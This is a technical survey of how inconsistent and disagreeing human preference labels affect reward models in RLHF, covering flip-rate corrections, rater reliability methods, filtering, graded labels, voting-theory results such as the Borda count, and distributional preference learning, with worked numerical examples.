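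Agreement also depends heavily on the pair. In the summarization project, researchers agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, between two samples from the same model, and about 80% on the easiest. When they discussed the comparisons, agreement rose to about 95%. Many of their disagreements may therefore have come from details that one researcher had missed, although discussion can also make people conform. On a subset of the data, taking the majority of three raters' labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If each label had an independent 72% chance of matching on every pair, the majority would have matched 81% of the time. A majority helps less than this when some pairs are hard for everyone.

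In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 judgments on each of 500 pairs of answers to open-ended requests, 12,500 labels in all. They measured disagreement by the entropy of the labels rather than by percentage agreement, and found that it was often high. For some pairs, raters spread almost evenly over all the options. Most datasets have too few judgments per pair to show this. For example, when three raters judge a pair, exactly two of them choose A about 38% of the time, whether A's true share is 50% or 80%.

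Jiang and colleagues also found that reward models tracked human ratings less closely on pairs that people disagreed about or considered about equally good. Part of that drop comes from how the pairs were selected, since keeping only cases with small differences usually lowers correlations. Each of their 25 labels comes from a different person, so the labels can't show whether any one person would give the same answer again.

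### Answers without a prior preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on survey research to argue that some responses may not express a preference that existed before the question. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political questions at different times often gave nearly unrelated answers, as if they had no opinion to report. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. With a constructed preference, by contrast, the person does weigh real considerations, but which ones depends on what comes to mind at that moment.

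Ghafouri and colleagues take their examples from PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot replies. One rater gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers examined 44 cases in which a rater's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement failures such as careless reading, and one as a real but unsettled view.

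These proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers chose the cases for their inconsistency. The classification also relies partly on content, so a changed score for a greeting counts as a non-attitude almost by definition. Scores are also a harsher test of consistency than comparisons. A rater in a generous mood may score every answer higher, but a shift that affects both answers equally cancels out when the rater chooses between them. The person who gave the greeting a 10 and a 100 might still prefer it to a rude reply every time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, but they worry more about judgments of harm, neutrality and other contested values.

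They also accept that a random-utility model can describe some constructed preferences. If a rater chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, that is a weak preference for A, and a developer can reasonably train on it. But the model cannot represent the absence of a preference. A rater who clicks at random because they have no view produces the same even split as one who has read both answers carefully and finds them equally good, so the fitted utility gap is zero in both cases.

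Inconsistency is more harmful when it follows a pattern. If indifferent raters tend to choose whichever answer appears first, randomizing the order turns this bias into ordinary noise. Changing the order does not remove a habit of choosing the longer answer.

### What a contrary label costs

Under the Plackett–Luce rule, the probability of an error approaches zero as the reward gap grows. With a gap of 6, a rater chooses the worse answer with probability σ(−6), or about 0.25%. Real raters would find it hard to be this accurate. The contractors who worked for Christiano and colleagues judged hundreds or thousands of pairs of video clips and spent three to five seconds on an average comparison.

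An alternative is to add a fixed flip rate e, the probability that the recorded label is the opposite of the one the rule would have produced:

P(A over B) = (1 − 2e) × σ(r_A − r_B) + e.

Christiano and colleagues assumed, rather than estimated, that a tenth of responses are completely random. This corresponds to e = 0.05, because half of the random responses match the intended answer by chance. With a gap of 6, the probability of a contrary label is now 0.9 × 0.25% + 5%, or 5.2%.

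The table compares the two models when a rater picks the answer with the lower reward. The penalty is the amount the label subtracts from the log-likelihood. The pull is how strongly the label moves the two rewards toward each other during training.

| Reward gap | Probability, rule | Probability, e = 0.05 | Penalty, rule | Penalty, e = 0.05 | Pull, rule | Pull, e = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
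| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 15.7% | 2.13 | 1.85 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 6.6% | 4.02 | 2.72 | 0.98 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 0.25% | 5.2% | 6.00 | 2.95 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

At a gap of 6, including the flip rate cuts the penalty for one contrary label from about 6.0 to 2.95 and almost eliminates the label's influence on the fit. Under the ordinary rule, more surprising labels have more influence. With the flip rate included, a contrary label's influence peaks at a gap of about 1.5 and then declines, because a very surprising label is most likely a slip.

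If raters do make random slips and the developer ignores them, the rewards can't fit the data exactly. Suppose the true reward gap is 3 between A and B and 3 between B and C, and so 6 between A and C. If raters reverse their choice with probability e = 0.05, they prefer A to B 90.7% of the time, B to C just as often, and A to C 94.8% of the time. The log-odds are 2.28, 2.28 and 2.90, but under Bradley–Terry the third should be the sum of the first two, 4.56. The fitted rewards therefore understate all three gaps, the widest by the most.

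Adding noise to the choice rule has the same effect on choices as shrinking every utility gap by the same factor, so choices alone can't distinguish the two. Errors from this noise vanish once a gap is wide enough, while slips still occur. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for training programs on preferences between clips of behavior, simulates raters with both kinds of error. One setting controls how sharply choices depend on the reward gap, and another sets a fixed probability of flipping the finished choice.

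A single flip rate still implies that raters are equally likely to err on every prompt. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, let the error rate vary with the prompt and answer, because complex or ambiguous prompts lead to more disagreement. For example, a rater might mislabel one comparison in a hundred when judging jokes, but a third of them when judging answers about tax law.

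To show how widely noise varies, Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab, a program that looks for mislabeled data, on five public datasets. It flagged 3.6% of the labels in HelpSteer, 39.0% in Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 47.8% in SHP, which comes from Reddit. Cleanlab flags labels that conflict with a model's predictions, and a rater's unusual taste can cause a conflict as easily as a slip can, so these percentages are not measured error rates. They also scored each answer on its own. That suits HelpSteer, where raters scored individual answers, but HH-RLHF and SHP record comparisons. A good answer that lost to a better one may look like a labeling error when it is scored without the winner, which could account for part of the high figures for those two datasets.

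### Correcting the loss

The simplest correction is label smoothing. If the rater chose A, the developer trains the model as if A had won with probability 1 − e:

loss = −(1 − e) log σ(d) − e log σ(−d), where d = r_A − r_B.

With e = 0.05 and one label, the loss is smallest at a gap of 2.94, whereas the ordinary loss keeps shrinking as the gap grows. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant for graded labels, in which the target probability falls from 0.95 for "significantly better" to 0.65 for "negligibly better".

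Label smoothing shrinks the estimated gap between two options but doesn't correct for flipped labels. When seven of ten raters choose A, the ordinary fit gives a gap of 0.85. Smoothing with e = 0.05 lowers the target from 70% to 68% and the gap to 0.75. But if 5% of the labels really are flipped, the share choosing A without flips would be 72.2% and the gap would be 0.96, so smoothing moves the estimate further from the correct value.

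A flip-corrected loss moves it in the right one. Robust DPO, which Chowdhury and colleagues proposed in 2024, replaces the ordinary loss for a label that favors A with

[(1 − e) × L(A won) − e × L(B won)] / (1 − 2e),

in which L is the ordinary loss. Suppose the rater meant to choose A. The record is correct with probability 1 − e and reversed with probability e. When one averages the corrected loss over these two cases, the L(B won) terms cancel and exactly L(A won) remains. On average, the developer trains on the loss that clean labels would have given. For the seven-to-three split, the fitted gap is 0.96, the same as when the developer maximizes the likelihood of the flip model.

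The two methods treat individual labels differently, though. With a gap of 6 and e = 0.05, a contrary label has a pull of 1.05 under the corrected loss, compared with 0.04 under the flip likelihood. Under the corrected loss, labels that confirm the model's prediction also keep pushing the rewards apart, with a strength of at least 0.056 however wide the gap is. If all the labels for a pair agree, the corrected loss falls without limit as the gap widens, which is risky when most pairs have only one label.

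Both the flip likelihood and the corrected loss need the right value of e, which can't be determined from one pair's votes. A 70% share fits e = 0 with a gap of 0.85, e = 0.05 with a gap of 0.96, or e = 0.2 with a gap of 1.61. Training magnifies the differences between these gaps. With β = 0.1, the earlier ratio of about 4,800 to one for A over B becomes 14,000 to one if e = 0.05 and nearly 10 million to one if e = 0.2. A developer could estimate e from pairs with an obvious winner, where the rule predicts almost no errors, but someone has to decide which pairs qualify.

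### Learning which raters to trust

If the dataset records who gave each label, the model can give each rater a separate flip rate. Xi Chen and colleagues did this in 2013 with Crowd-BT, a version of Bradley–Terry for crowdsourced comparisons. It estimates the rewards and the flip rates together, so a rater who often contradicts the fitted rewards gets a high flip rate and less influence. The data alone can't rule out that all the rewards have the opposite sign and the apparently careful raters are answering backwards, so the developer has to assume that most raters do better than chance.

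Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, apply the same formula to ordinary chatbot users, who have no obligation to read either answer. Each user has an attentiveness η between 0 and 1, and chooses the first answer with probability

1/2 + η × (p − 1/2),

where p is the share of all people who prefer it. A fully attentive user follows p, and a user with η = 0 tosses a coin. This is a flip rate of (1 − η)/2.

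Cai and Li take the two answers from models of different strength. If both came from the same model, p would average one half, and attentive users could not be told apart from users who choose at random. With different models, users who choose the stronger model's answers more often are probably paying attention. The developer still needs to know the true win rate, which is how often attentive users prefer the stronger model. A user who chooses its answers 60% of the time could be fully attentive with a true win rate of 60%, or barely attentive (η = 0.2) with a true win rate of 100%. For most of their analysis, Cai and Li assume that the win rate is known and the same for all users, and they suggest that experts could estimate it from a few tens of labeled samples.

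Judging one user also takes many labels. Suppose attentive users choose the stronger model 70% of the time, and the developer keeps everyone who chooses it at least 12 times out of 20. This rule keeps a quarter of the users who choose at random and drops 11% of the attentive ones. It also drops most people who read carefully but like the two models equally.

Another approach is to have several raters judge the same pair. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method in 1979. It starts with a guess about the correct label for each pair, such as the majority vote, and estimates how accurate each rater is against those guesses. It then revises the guesses by giving accurate raters more weight, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Suppose three raters with an accuracy of 60% choose A and two with an accuracy of 90% choose B. The evidence for A is (0.6/0.4)³,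 or 3.4, and the evidence for B is (0.9/0.1)², or 81. The method therefore gives B a probability of 96%, even though most of the raters chose A.

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) apply this method to DPO. They object that standard training treats a three-to-two vote like a five-to-zero vote. For each rater, they estimate a table of how often that person says "A", "tie" or "B" for each possible correct label, which can identify someone who calls a tie to avoid committing. A rater's reliability is their average chance of giving the correct label. Pairs on which reliable raters agree get more weight in training, but a pair that splits them evenly still influences the model, with a weight of one half.

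This method doesn't need a flip rate in advance, but it needs several labels per pair and assumes that each pair has one true preference and that raters make errors independently. Huang and colleagues describe the true preference as a statistical summary, not an objectively correct answer, but the calculation is the same either way. If 70% of raters always prefer concise answers and 30% always prefer detailed ones, the method takes the majority's choices as correct and gives the minority very low reliability. It then weights raters by reliability when measuring consensus, so a firm 70–30 disagreement looks almost unanimous.

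### Six levels of simulated noise

*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) tested how well reward models perform as labels become less accurate. Six language models, three Gemma and Llama models and a fine-tuned version of each, generated answers to prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. Existing reward models served as simulated raters. The probability of a correct label was σ(βΔ), where Δ is the difference between the simulated rater's scores for the two answers and β, here, sets how careful the rater is. Six values of β, from 0.5 to 10, gave error rates between 5% and 38%, with 40,000 labels at each level.

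The researchers compared Bradley–Terry with a plain classifier, which takes one answer at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. They used the classifier's log-odds as the reward. They tested each reward model by using it to pick the best of 500 new answers, then checked how the simulated rater scored that pick. Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, and the classifier did better at higher error rates.

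The simulated labels were drawn with probability σ(βΔ), so they follow Bradley–Terry exactly, with rewards equal to β times the rater's scores. The method therefore did worse at high noise because it had to learn from a limited number of noisy labels, not because it had a wrong model of how raters err. Sun and colleagues didn't test fixed flips, for which Bradley–Terry would be the wrong model.

Choosing the best of 500 answers also depends only on their order. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to order answers correctly, which is true for this kind of selection. If the flip rate is below one half, the better answer in any pair still wins most of their comparisons, so enough labels recover the order without correcting for the flips. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also depends on the sizes of the gaps between rewards, and a classifier could rank answers well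 but still get those sizes wrong.

### When the noise is an opinion

Many developers remove the labels they distrust instead of correcting the loss. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) started with 40 million preference pairs and kept 26 million. In the automated large-scale stage, a pair is kept without relabeling if an earlier reward model predicts the recorded choice with enough confidence. Other pairs go through further automatic checks. The resulting reward models led seven benchmarks at release. Those benchmarks test qualities such as correctness, safety and agreement with typical preferences, so a model could score well on them even if filtering had removed most of the information about less common tastes from its data.

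Suppose 70% of people prefer concise answers, 30% prefer detailed ones, and everyone chooses consistently. A reward model trained on their choices predicts that the concise answer wins. If the developer discards half of the labels that contradict this prediction, 70 concise choices remain for every 15 detailed ones. The concise share rises from 70% to 82%, and the fitted reward gap rises from 0.85 to 1.54. A reward model trained on the filtered data will give the concise answer a higher probability of winning, so a second round of filtering could remove still more of the minority's choices.

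Pan and colleagues address the same problem with a more elaborate method. It compares each label with the model's predictions for similar texts and leaves out a set fraction of the data, mainly labels that contradict the local consensus. This works well on random slips, which should not cluster. But people who share an unusual taste will contradict the consensus in the same way on many similar prompts, and the method cannot distinguish their sincere labels from errors.

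Even filtering raters by their consistency with themselves can change the result. In PluriHarms, where people score how harmful prompts are, Ghafouri and colleagues identified raters who gave very different scores to similar prompts. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters tend to judge more permissively, but careless scoring could also explain the gap. Someone who scores at random averages about 50, so if most of the prompts are fairly harmful, careless raters will look permissive without holding permissive views.

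The filter improves the data if carelessness explains the difference, but it removes an opinion if people with permissive views also find these cases harder to place on a scale. Demographic and ideological traits explained little or none of the variation in consistency, so the filter may not exclude any recognizable group, though it could still exclude a point of view. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether such filtering produces better reward models.

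### Near-equal answers, ties and grades

Many inconsistent labels come from pairs of responses that are similar in quality, and such pairs are common. Sun and colleagues found that pairs sampled at random from one model differed in reward about as little as pairs selected to be similar. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* noted in 2019 that similar pairs have no unambiguous correct answer.

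Forcing raters to choose between equal answers is harmless in principle if they break ties at random, because half will choose each answer and the fitted gap will be zero. But one label can't show an even split, and people rarely break ties at random. If they habitually favor, for example, the answer with more bullet points, that habit determines most of the labels on close pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry model's formula for information, these are also the most informative pairs.

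One remedy is to let raters say that the answers are equally good. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017, recording each tie as half a vote for each clip. The loss on a tie is smallest when the two rewards are equal, so training pulls them together. Raters could also say that they couldn't compare the clips, and those pairs were dropped. This second option is useful because "equally good" is itself a judgment about the answers, and a rater may not have an opinion. Survey researchers have found that adding a "don't know" option can greatly change the distribution of answers.

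Counting a tie as half a vote for each answer loses information, because two raters who each call a tie produce the same totals as two who strongly prefer opposite answers. Afsharrad and colleagues instead use an ordered logit model, which gives ties and degrees of preference their own probabilities. In this model, the rater perceives the gap between the answers' rewards plus logistic noise, and compares the result with a set of thresholds. If the noisy gap falls in a band around zero, the rater says the answers are about the same. The rater says one answer is "slightly better" if the gap falls outside that band, and "much better" if it passes a further threshold.

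Suppose the thresholds are at 0.5 and 2 on each side of zero. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, the model predicts "A much better" 27% of the time, "A slightly better" 35%, "about the same" 20%, "B slightly better" 14% and "B much better" 5%. A "much better" label is therefore evidence of a larger reward gap than a "slightly better" label, and an "about the same" label is evidence of a small gap.

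Earlier methods also used graded labels, but with numbers that developers chose by hand. For Llama 2, Meta tried adding 3, 2, 1 or 0 to the required reward gap, depending on the grade. The HelpSteer2 team multiplied the loss by 3, 2 or 1. Afsharrad and colleagues instead learn the thresholds from the data along with the rewards. They report matching or beating the hand-tuned methods, and their model predicts a held-out label to within one grade about 85% of the time. This measure is lenient because it counts "slightly better" as correct when the rater said "about the same".

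The thresholds are the same for everyone, so the model assumes that all raters mean the same thing by "slightly". A cautious rater who never says "much better" will therefore appear to have weaker preferences than a blunt rater with the same tastes. The model also assumes that stronger labels reflect wider gaps, which should make those labels more repeatable. The retest rates of 73.9% and 58.6% suggest that they are, but 75 comparisons are too few to confirm it.

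Developers who collect ties often discard them. Huang and colleagues remove every pair that their method predicts to be a tie, because DPO needs a winner and a loser. This keeps arbitrary labels out of the training data, but it also removes the evidence that two answers are equally good. Without that evidence, nothing in the data stops a reward model from giving the two answers very different scores. Jiang and colleagues found reward models doing this with answers that people rated about the same.

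## What a single reward recovers when raters disagree

If one rater always prefers concise answers and another always prefers detailed ones, a standard reward model still gives each answer a single number for both. This number generally doesn't track the average of the raters' utilities. Developers would like it to, because training on it would then raise average satisfaction.

### Averaging logistic curves

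In a mixed logit, each rater follows the Bradley–Terry model with their own utilities. If each comparison goes to a random rater, the share of choices for A over B is

average over raters of σ(u_A − u_B).

With a suitable distribution of tastes, this formula can approximate any random-utility model as closely as one likes. The Bradley–Terry fit finds the single gap d at which σ(d) equals A's share of the choices. This d usually differs from the average gap, because the logistic curve flattens at both ends. Suppose half the raters have a gap of 4 between answers A and B, in A's favor, and the other half have a gap of 0. The average gap is 2, which would give A 88% of the choices. The actual share is the average of 98% and 50%, or 74%, so the fitted gap is only 1.05.

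The order can be wrong too, as Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, show with two groups of raters. Suppose 70% of raters value an answer at +1 and 30% value it at −5, against an alternative that everyone values at 0. The answer's average utility is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8. Its share of the choices is

0.7 × σ(1) + 0.3 × σ(−5) = 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.007 = 51.4%,

so its fitted reward is about +0.055. If the minority valued the answer at −50, the average would fall to −14.3, but the fitted reward would hardly move, to 0.047. A rater who already rejects the answer more than 99% of the time has almost no way to show a stronger dislike. Once more than about 68.4% of raters value the answer at +1, it wins most of the choices no matter how much the others dislike it, because 0.684 × 0.731 is already one half.

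With equal starting probabilities and β = 0.1, the ideal trained model would write this answer 63% of the time, compared with 0.03% if the reward had equaled the average utility.

### Strong preferences count for less

Aouad and colleagues also work out whose preferences the standard fit favors. They describe each answer by a list of features and each rater by a list of weights on those features. If the feature differences between paired answers follow a normal distribution centered on zero, the fitted reward weights point in the direction of a weighted average of the raters' own weights. Each rater's influence in that average is the mean of p(1 − p) over the pairs, where p is the rater's probability of choosing the first answer. This mean is 0.25 for a rater who is equally likely to choose either answer and close to zero for one who is certain.

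Suppose that rhyme and humor are independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that 80% of raters care only about rhyme, with a weight of 1, while 20% care only about humor, with a weight of 4. Each feature then has an average weight of 0.8. The mean of p(1 − p) is 0.207 for the raters who care about rhyme and 0.091 for those who care about humor. The fitted weights are therefore proportional to 0.8 × 0.207 for rhyme and 0.8 × 0.091 for humor, so the reward model weights rhyme 2.3 times as heavily as humor.

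The researchers' formula implies that the standard fit limits the influence of the raters who care most. As a humor lover's weight grows, the mean of p(1 − p) shrinks roughly in proportion, so the product of the two levels off, in this example at about 1.9 times a rhyme lover's contribution. Caring a hundred times as much therefore barely increases a humor lover's influence. The researchers' conclusion that the fit ignores these raters in the limit is too strong, because the product doesn't fall to zero.

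### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues propose a sign estimator, which uses only the direction of each majority. The ordinary loss fits the model to the share of choices, while the sign estimator finds the rewards whose order contradicts the fewest labels.

A single reward recovers the order of average utilities if tastes are symmetric, meaning that for any two answers, the raters' utility gaps are spread equally on both sides of the average gap. Suppose the average gap d favors A. For every rater with a gap of d + e, there is another with a gap of d − e, and their chances of choosing A, σ(d + e) and σ(d − e), add up to more than one, so A wins most of the choices. Mixed logits with normally distributed tastes, the kind economists use most, satisfy this condition.

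The standard fit can go wrong even when tastes are symmetric. Suppose half the raters value rhyme at 2 and slang at −1, while the other half value slang at 1 and don't care about rhyme. On average, rhyme is worth 1 and slang is worth 0. The standard fit still gives slang 23% of the weight it gives rhyme, because the raters who like slang have weaker preferences overall. The sign estimator would give slang no weight.

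The sign estimator would not help with the 70/30 population, though. The answer wins 51.4% of the choices, so the estimator also ranks it above the alternative. The developer has to assume that raters' tastes are symmetric around the average, but in this population 70% of raters lie 1.8 above the average and 30% lie 4.2 below it. The assumption fails here because a minority has much more at stake, which is the same situation that makes average utility appealing.

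The method has other drawbacks. Halving its error takes about eight times as many labels, compared with four times for most estimators. Finding the rewards with the fewest contradictions is computationally hard, so the researchers use a smooth approximation that becomes steeper during training. The method also recovers only the order of the answers, or the direction of the weights when rewards are weighted sums of features. It does not recover the sizes of the gaps between rewards, which training with a KL penalty needs.

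Aouad and colleagues tested the estimator on 200 "digital twins", personas built from real Americans' answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini, playing each persona, judged 43,834 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They fitted a utility function to each persona's judgments and drew simulated labels from those functions, so they knew the true average. With 200,000 labels, the angle between the estimated and true average weights was 63° with the standard fit and 41° with the sign estimator. The share of pairs ordered differently from the population's average preferences fell from 12% to 8%.

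The simulated tastes were not symmetric, so the improvement does not depend on the assumption holding exactly. But simulated personas made all the choices, and each persona's labels followed a logistic curve by construction, which leaves out the slips and habits of real raters. The 41° error is also still large, since an estimate unrelated to the truth would be off by about 90°.

### The Borda count

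Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, characterize the standard fit without assuming anything about how tastes vary. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, the rater's mood or the instructions the rater followed. They prove that the fitted rewards rank answers by their average win rate against all the other answers, which voting theorists call the Borda count.

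The reason is that the fit settles when the pushes on each reward cancel. If the developer compares every pair equally often, the wins that the model predicts for A must then equal the wins that A really has:

sum over rivals b of σ(r_A − r_b) = sum over rivals b of P(A over b).

The left side rises with r_A, so an answer with more wins must have a higher reward.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* illustrates this with five people choosing a favorite color. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. If a color gets one point each time a person ranks it above another color, red scores 7, blue 6 and green 2. Red gets the highest reward, although three of the five people prefer blue to every other color. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pairwise preferences in these rankings predicts that red beats blue 58% of the time, but the true figure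 is 40%. Red leads because all five people rank it above green, while only three rank blue above green.

The result therefore depends on how often the developer compares each pair. If raters see red against blue more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, blue gets the highest reward. The answers usually come from a language model, which produces some of them more often than others. If both answers in a pair are independent samples from the same model, the fit ranks answers by their win rate against that model's typical output. In this example, red comes first if the model produces green more than a fifth of the time, and blue comes first otherwise. So a developer could reverse the order of two answers by changing how often the model produces a third.

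Borda counts also give raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If two of the three who prefer blue claimed to like green more than red, red's score would fall from 7 to 5 and blue would win. Contractors paid to follow instructions have little to gain from this, but users who care about how a chatbot discusses a political topic might try it.

The Borda count discounts strong preferences because, as Siththaranjan and colleagues show, an answer's count is the average, over raters, of its percentile in each rater's own list. In their example, an assistant for college applicants could mention the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most of its users come from richer families and would slightly prefer to read about something else. A low-income student may need the information to afford college, but can only rank it first. The fitted reward is therefore higher for leaving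 it out. The researchers add that limiting the influence of extreme preferences can also be a safeguard, since catering to the people with the most extreme views could be dangerous.

The theorem assumes that each answer's reward can be set independently. A neural network uses the same weights to compute every reward, so the result may be worse than a Borda count. Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that when rewards are weighted sums of features, the fit can even violate Pareto optimality, which requires an answer to rank above any other that everyone likes less.

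### Adding a third color

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* tests the color example on the language model Gemma 2 2B. The researchers generated 2,048 comparisons from the five rankings, used them to train a reward model, and then trained Gemma with PPO to name a favorite color. The trained model almost always said blue when the options were only red and blue, but almost always said red when the data also included green. A second copy of Gemma, trained with a form of Nash learning, said blue in both cases.

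The experiment had no human participants. The researchers also left out the KL penalty, so even a small lead in reward made the model almost certain to give the higher-reward answer. With a KL penalty of β = 1 and equal starting probabilities, the ideal model would have said red only 1.36 times as often as blue. The experiment confirms that the predicted reversal occurs in real training, but it can't show how often such reversals happen with ordinary preference data.

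The paper describes the reversal as a violation of IIA, whereas Xu and colleagues criticized standard methods for assuming IIA. Both criticisms are right because IIA refers to two different conditions. Xu and colleagues meant Luce's condition, which concerns how people choose. The reversal violates voting theory's IIA, which constrains the method that combines people's preferences. Under that condition, the group's order of red and blue may depend only on how each person orders red and blue, not on where anyone places green.

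In the color example, raters pick red and blue in a ratio of two to three whether or not green is an option, so Luce's condition holds for those two colors. The reward model still reverses their order when comparisons with green are added to the data, which violates the voting condition.

Many methods violate the voting condition. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that with three or more options, no deterministic method can satisfy it, respect unanimous preferences, and avoid copying one person's preferences. Maximal lotteries, the rule behind Nash learning, avoid this limit by choosing at random when no option beats all the others.

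### One label per pair

The standard fit can overrule a majority. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue that models trained this way still work as well as they do because developers can seldom afford more than one label per pair. They prove that if exactly one rater labels each pair of answers to a prompt, the fit has two properties it otherwise lacks. It gives the highest reward to an answer that beats every other answer (Condorcet consistency), and if the pairwise majorities form a complete order, the rewards reproduce it (pairwise majority consistency).

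The proof uses the Borda count. With one label per pair, every recorded share is 0% or 100%, so an answer's Borda count is the number of rivals it beats. An answer that beats all its rivals therefore comes first.

But the majority in this theorem is a majority of the recorded labels, and each pair has only one label. Suppose a different random person from the color example labels each pair. Blue wins both its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, and red wins both with probability 0.4 × 1 = 40%. In the remaining 24% of cases, the labels form a cycle and all three colors get the same reward. Red therefore gets the highest reward more often than blue, although 60% of people prefer blue to both other colors. If one person labels all three pairs instead, the reward model reproduces that person's ranking, and blue comes first 60% of the time.

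The condition is also met less often than it seems. It requires a label for every pair of answers to a prompt, which a ranking supplies, but the theorem doesn't help with prompts that have only one pair of answers. A reward model also shares its weights across prompts. If it trains on thousands of similar questions about colors, with one label per pair for each, the labels again add up to shares of 60% and 40%, and the Borda problem returns.

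Xiao and colleagues show that, even under their condition, the fit does not guarantee Pareto optimality or plain majority consistency, which requires that an answer ranked first by more than half of raters come first. They allow a rater's labels to form a cycle. Each pair in the cycle is unanimous because it has only one label, yet all the rewards are equal. They call the majority guarantees "largely incidental" because these result from the cost of labels, not from a decision about how to treat disagreement.

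For developers who do collect several labels per pair, they recommend training only on each pair's majority label. Rewards then rank answers by how many rivals each one beats, a voting method called the Copeland rule. Blue beats two colors, red one and green none. If every rater has a complete ranking, this method satisfies all four properties. But it discards minority preferences before fitting, so a 51% majority counts the same as a unanimous one.

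A less drastic change keeps the Bradley–Terry loss but gives some comparisons more weight. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) credits Hollender and Kraiczy with a weighting that enforces Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. According to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), another weighting protects the result against near-duplicate answers, such as "cat" and "feline".

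### A distribution instead of a number

None of these majority rules recovers average utility in general, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can using only comparisons. Suppose 60% of raters always choose A and 40% always choose B. If each rater's utility is 1 higher for the option they choose, A's average utility is 0.2 higher than B's. If the difference is 10 for the raters who choose B, B's average is 3.4 higher. Both cases produce the same labels, so even unlimited comparison data can't distinguish them.

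A single reward ranks answers correctly by average utility if each rater's departures from the average are independent across answers and have the same distribution for every answer. This condition is more plausible when the departures come from brief lapses of attention than when they come from lasting tastes.

The researchers' own proposal, distributional preference learning, aims to detect hidden context. The reward model gives each answer a range of possible utilities instead of one number. In one version, this range is a normal distribution with a mean m and a standard deviation s, both of which the model learns from the labels. The probability that a rater prefers A to B is then

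Φ((m_A − m_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)).

A second version spreads probability over a fixed set of utility values, so it can show two peaks. Both versions draw the utilities of A and B independently, as if a different person had judged each answer, so they can't represent a rater whose taste for rhyme raises both utilities. The spread includes each rater's own inconsistency as well as disagreement between raters.

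To test whether the method detects hidden context, the researchers used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Raters chose the more helpful answer in half of its comparisons and the more harmless answer in the other half, and the reward model's input doesn't include which instruction applied. The researchers measured r², the share of the variation in utility that differences between the answers explain. With the normal version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone and 0.53 for the two combined. With the second version, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The drop for the combined data shows that both versions detected the mixture. The absolute values mean little, since r² for the same helpfulness data differed so much between the two versions.

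They then tested the reward models on jailbreak prompts, which people design to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each prompt came with one safe answer and one harmful one. To score answers cautiously, the researchers used the first percentile of each answer's reward distribution instead of its mean, which penalizes an answer that might be very bad by some standard.

| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
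|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal, mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal, first percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed values, mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed values, first percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score favored the harmful answer about half as often as the standard model trained on both kinds of label, but it was two percentage points lower on helpfulness. The researchers tested only reward models and didn't train a chatbot on these scores. Caution also suits this particular conflict, because a helpful but harmful answer should lose. If raters disagreed about length or humor instead, scoring each answer by its harshest likely reception would favor bland answers that nobody strongly dislikes.

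### How much average utility can be lost

Comparisons can't identify average utility, so theorists have asked how much of it a method might lose. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure this loss with a ratio called distortion. They divide the best attainable average utility by the average utility the trained model delivers, and take the worst case over possible populations. A distortion of 1 would mean no loss.

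No method can guarantee a distortion below about k/2, where k measures how sharply each rater's choices respond to differences in utility. Nash learning achieves this bound, so with k = 10 it guarantees roughly a fifth of the best attainable average utility. The guarantee weakens as raters become more decisive, because their choices then reveal less about how strongly they feel.

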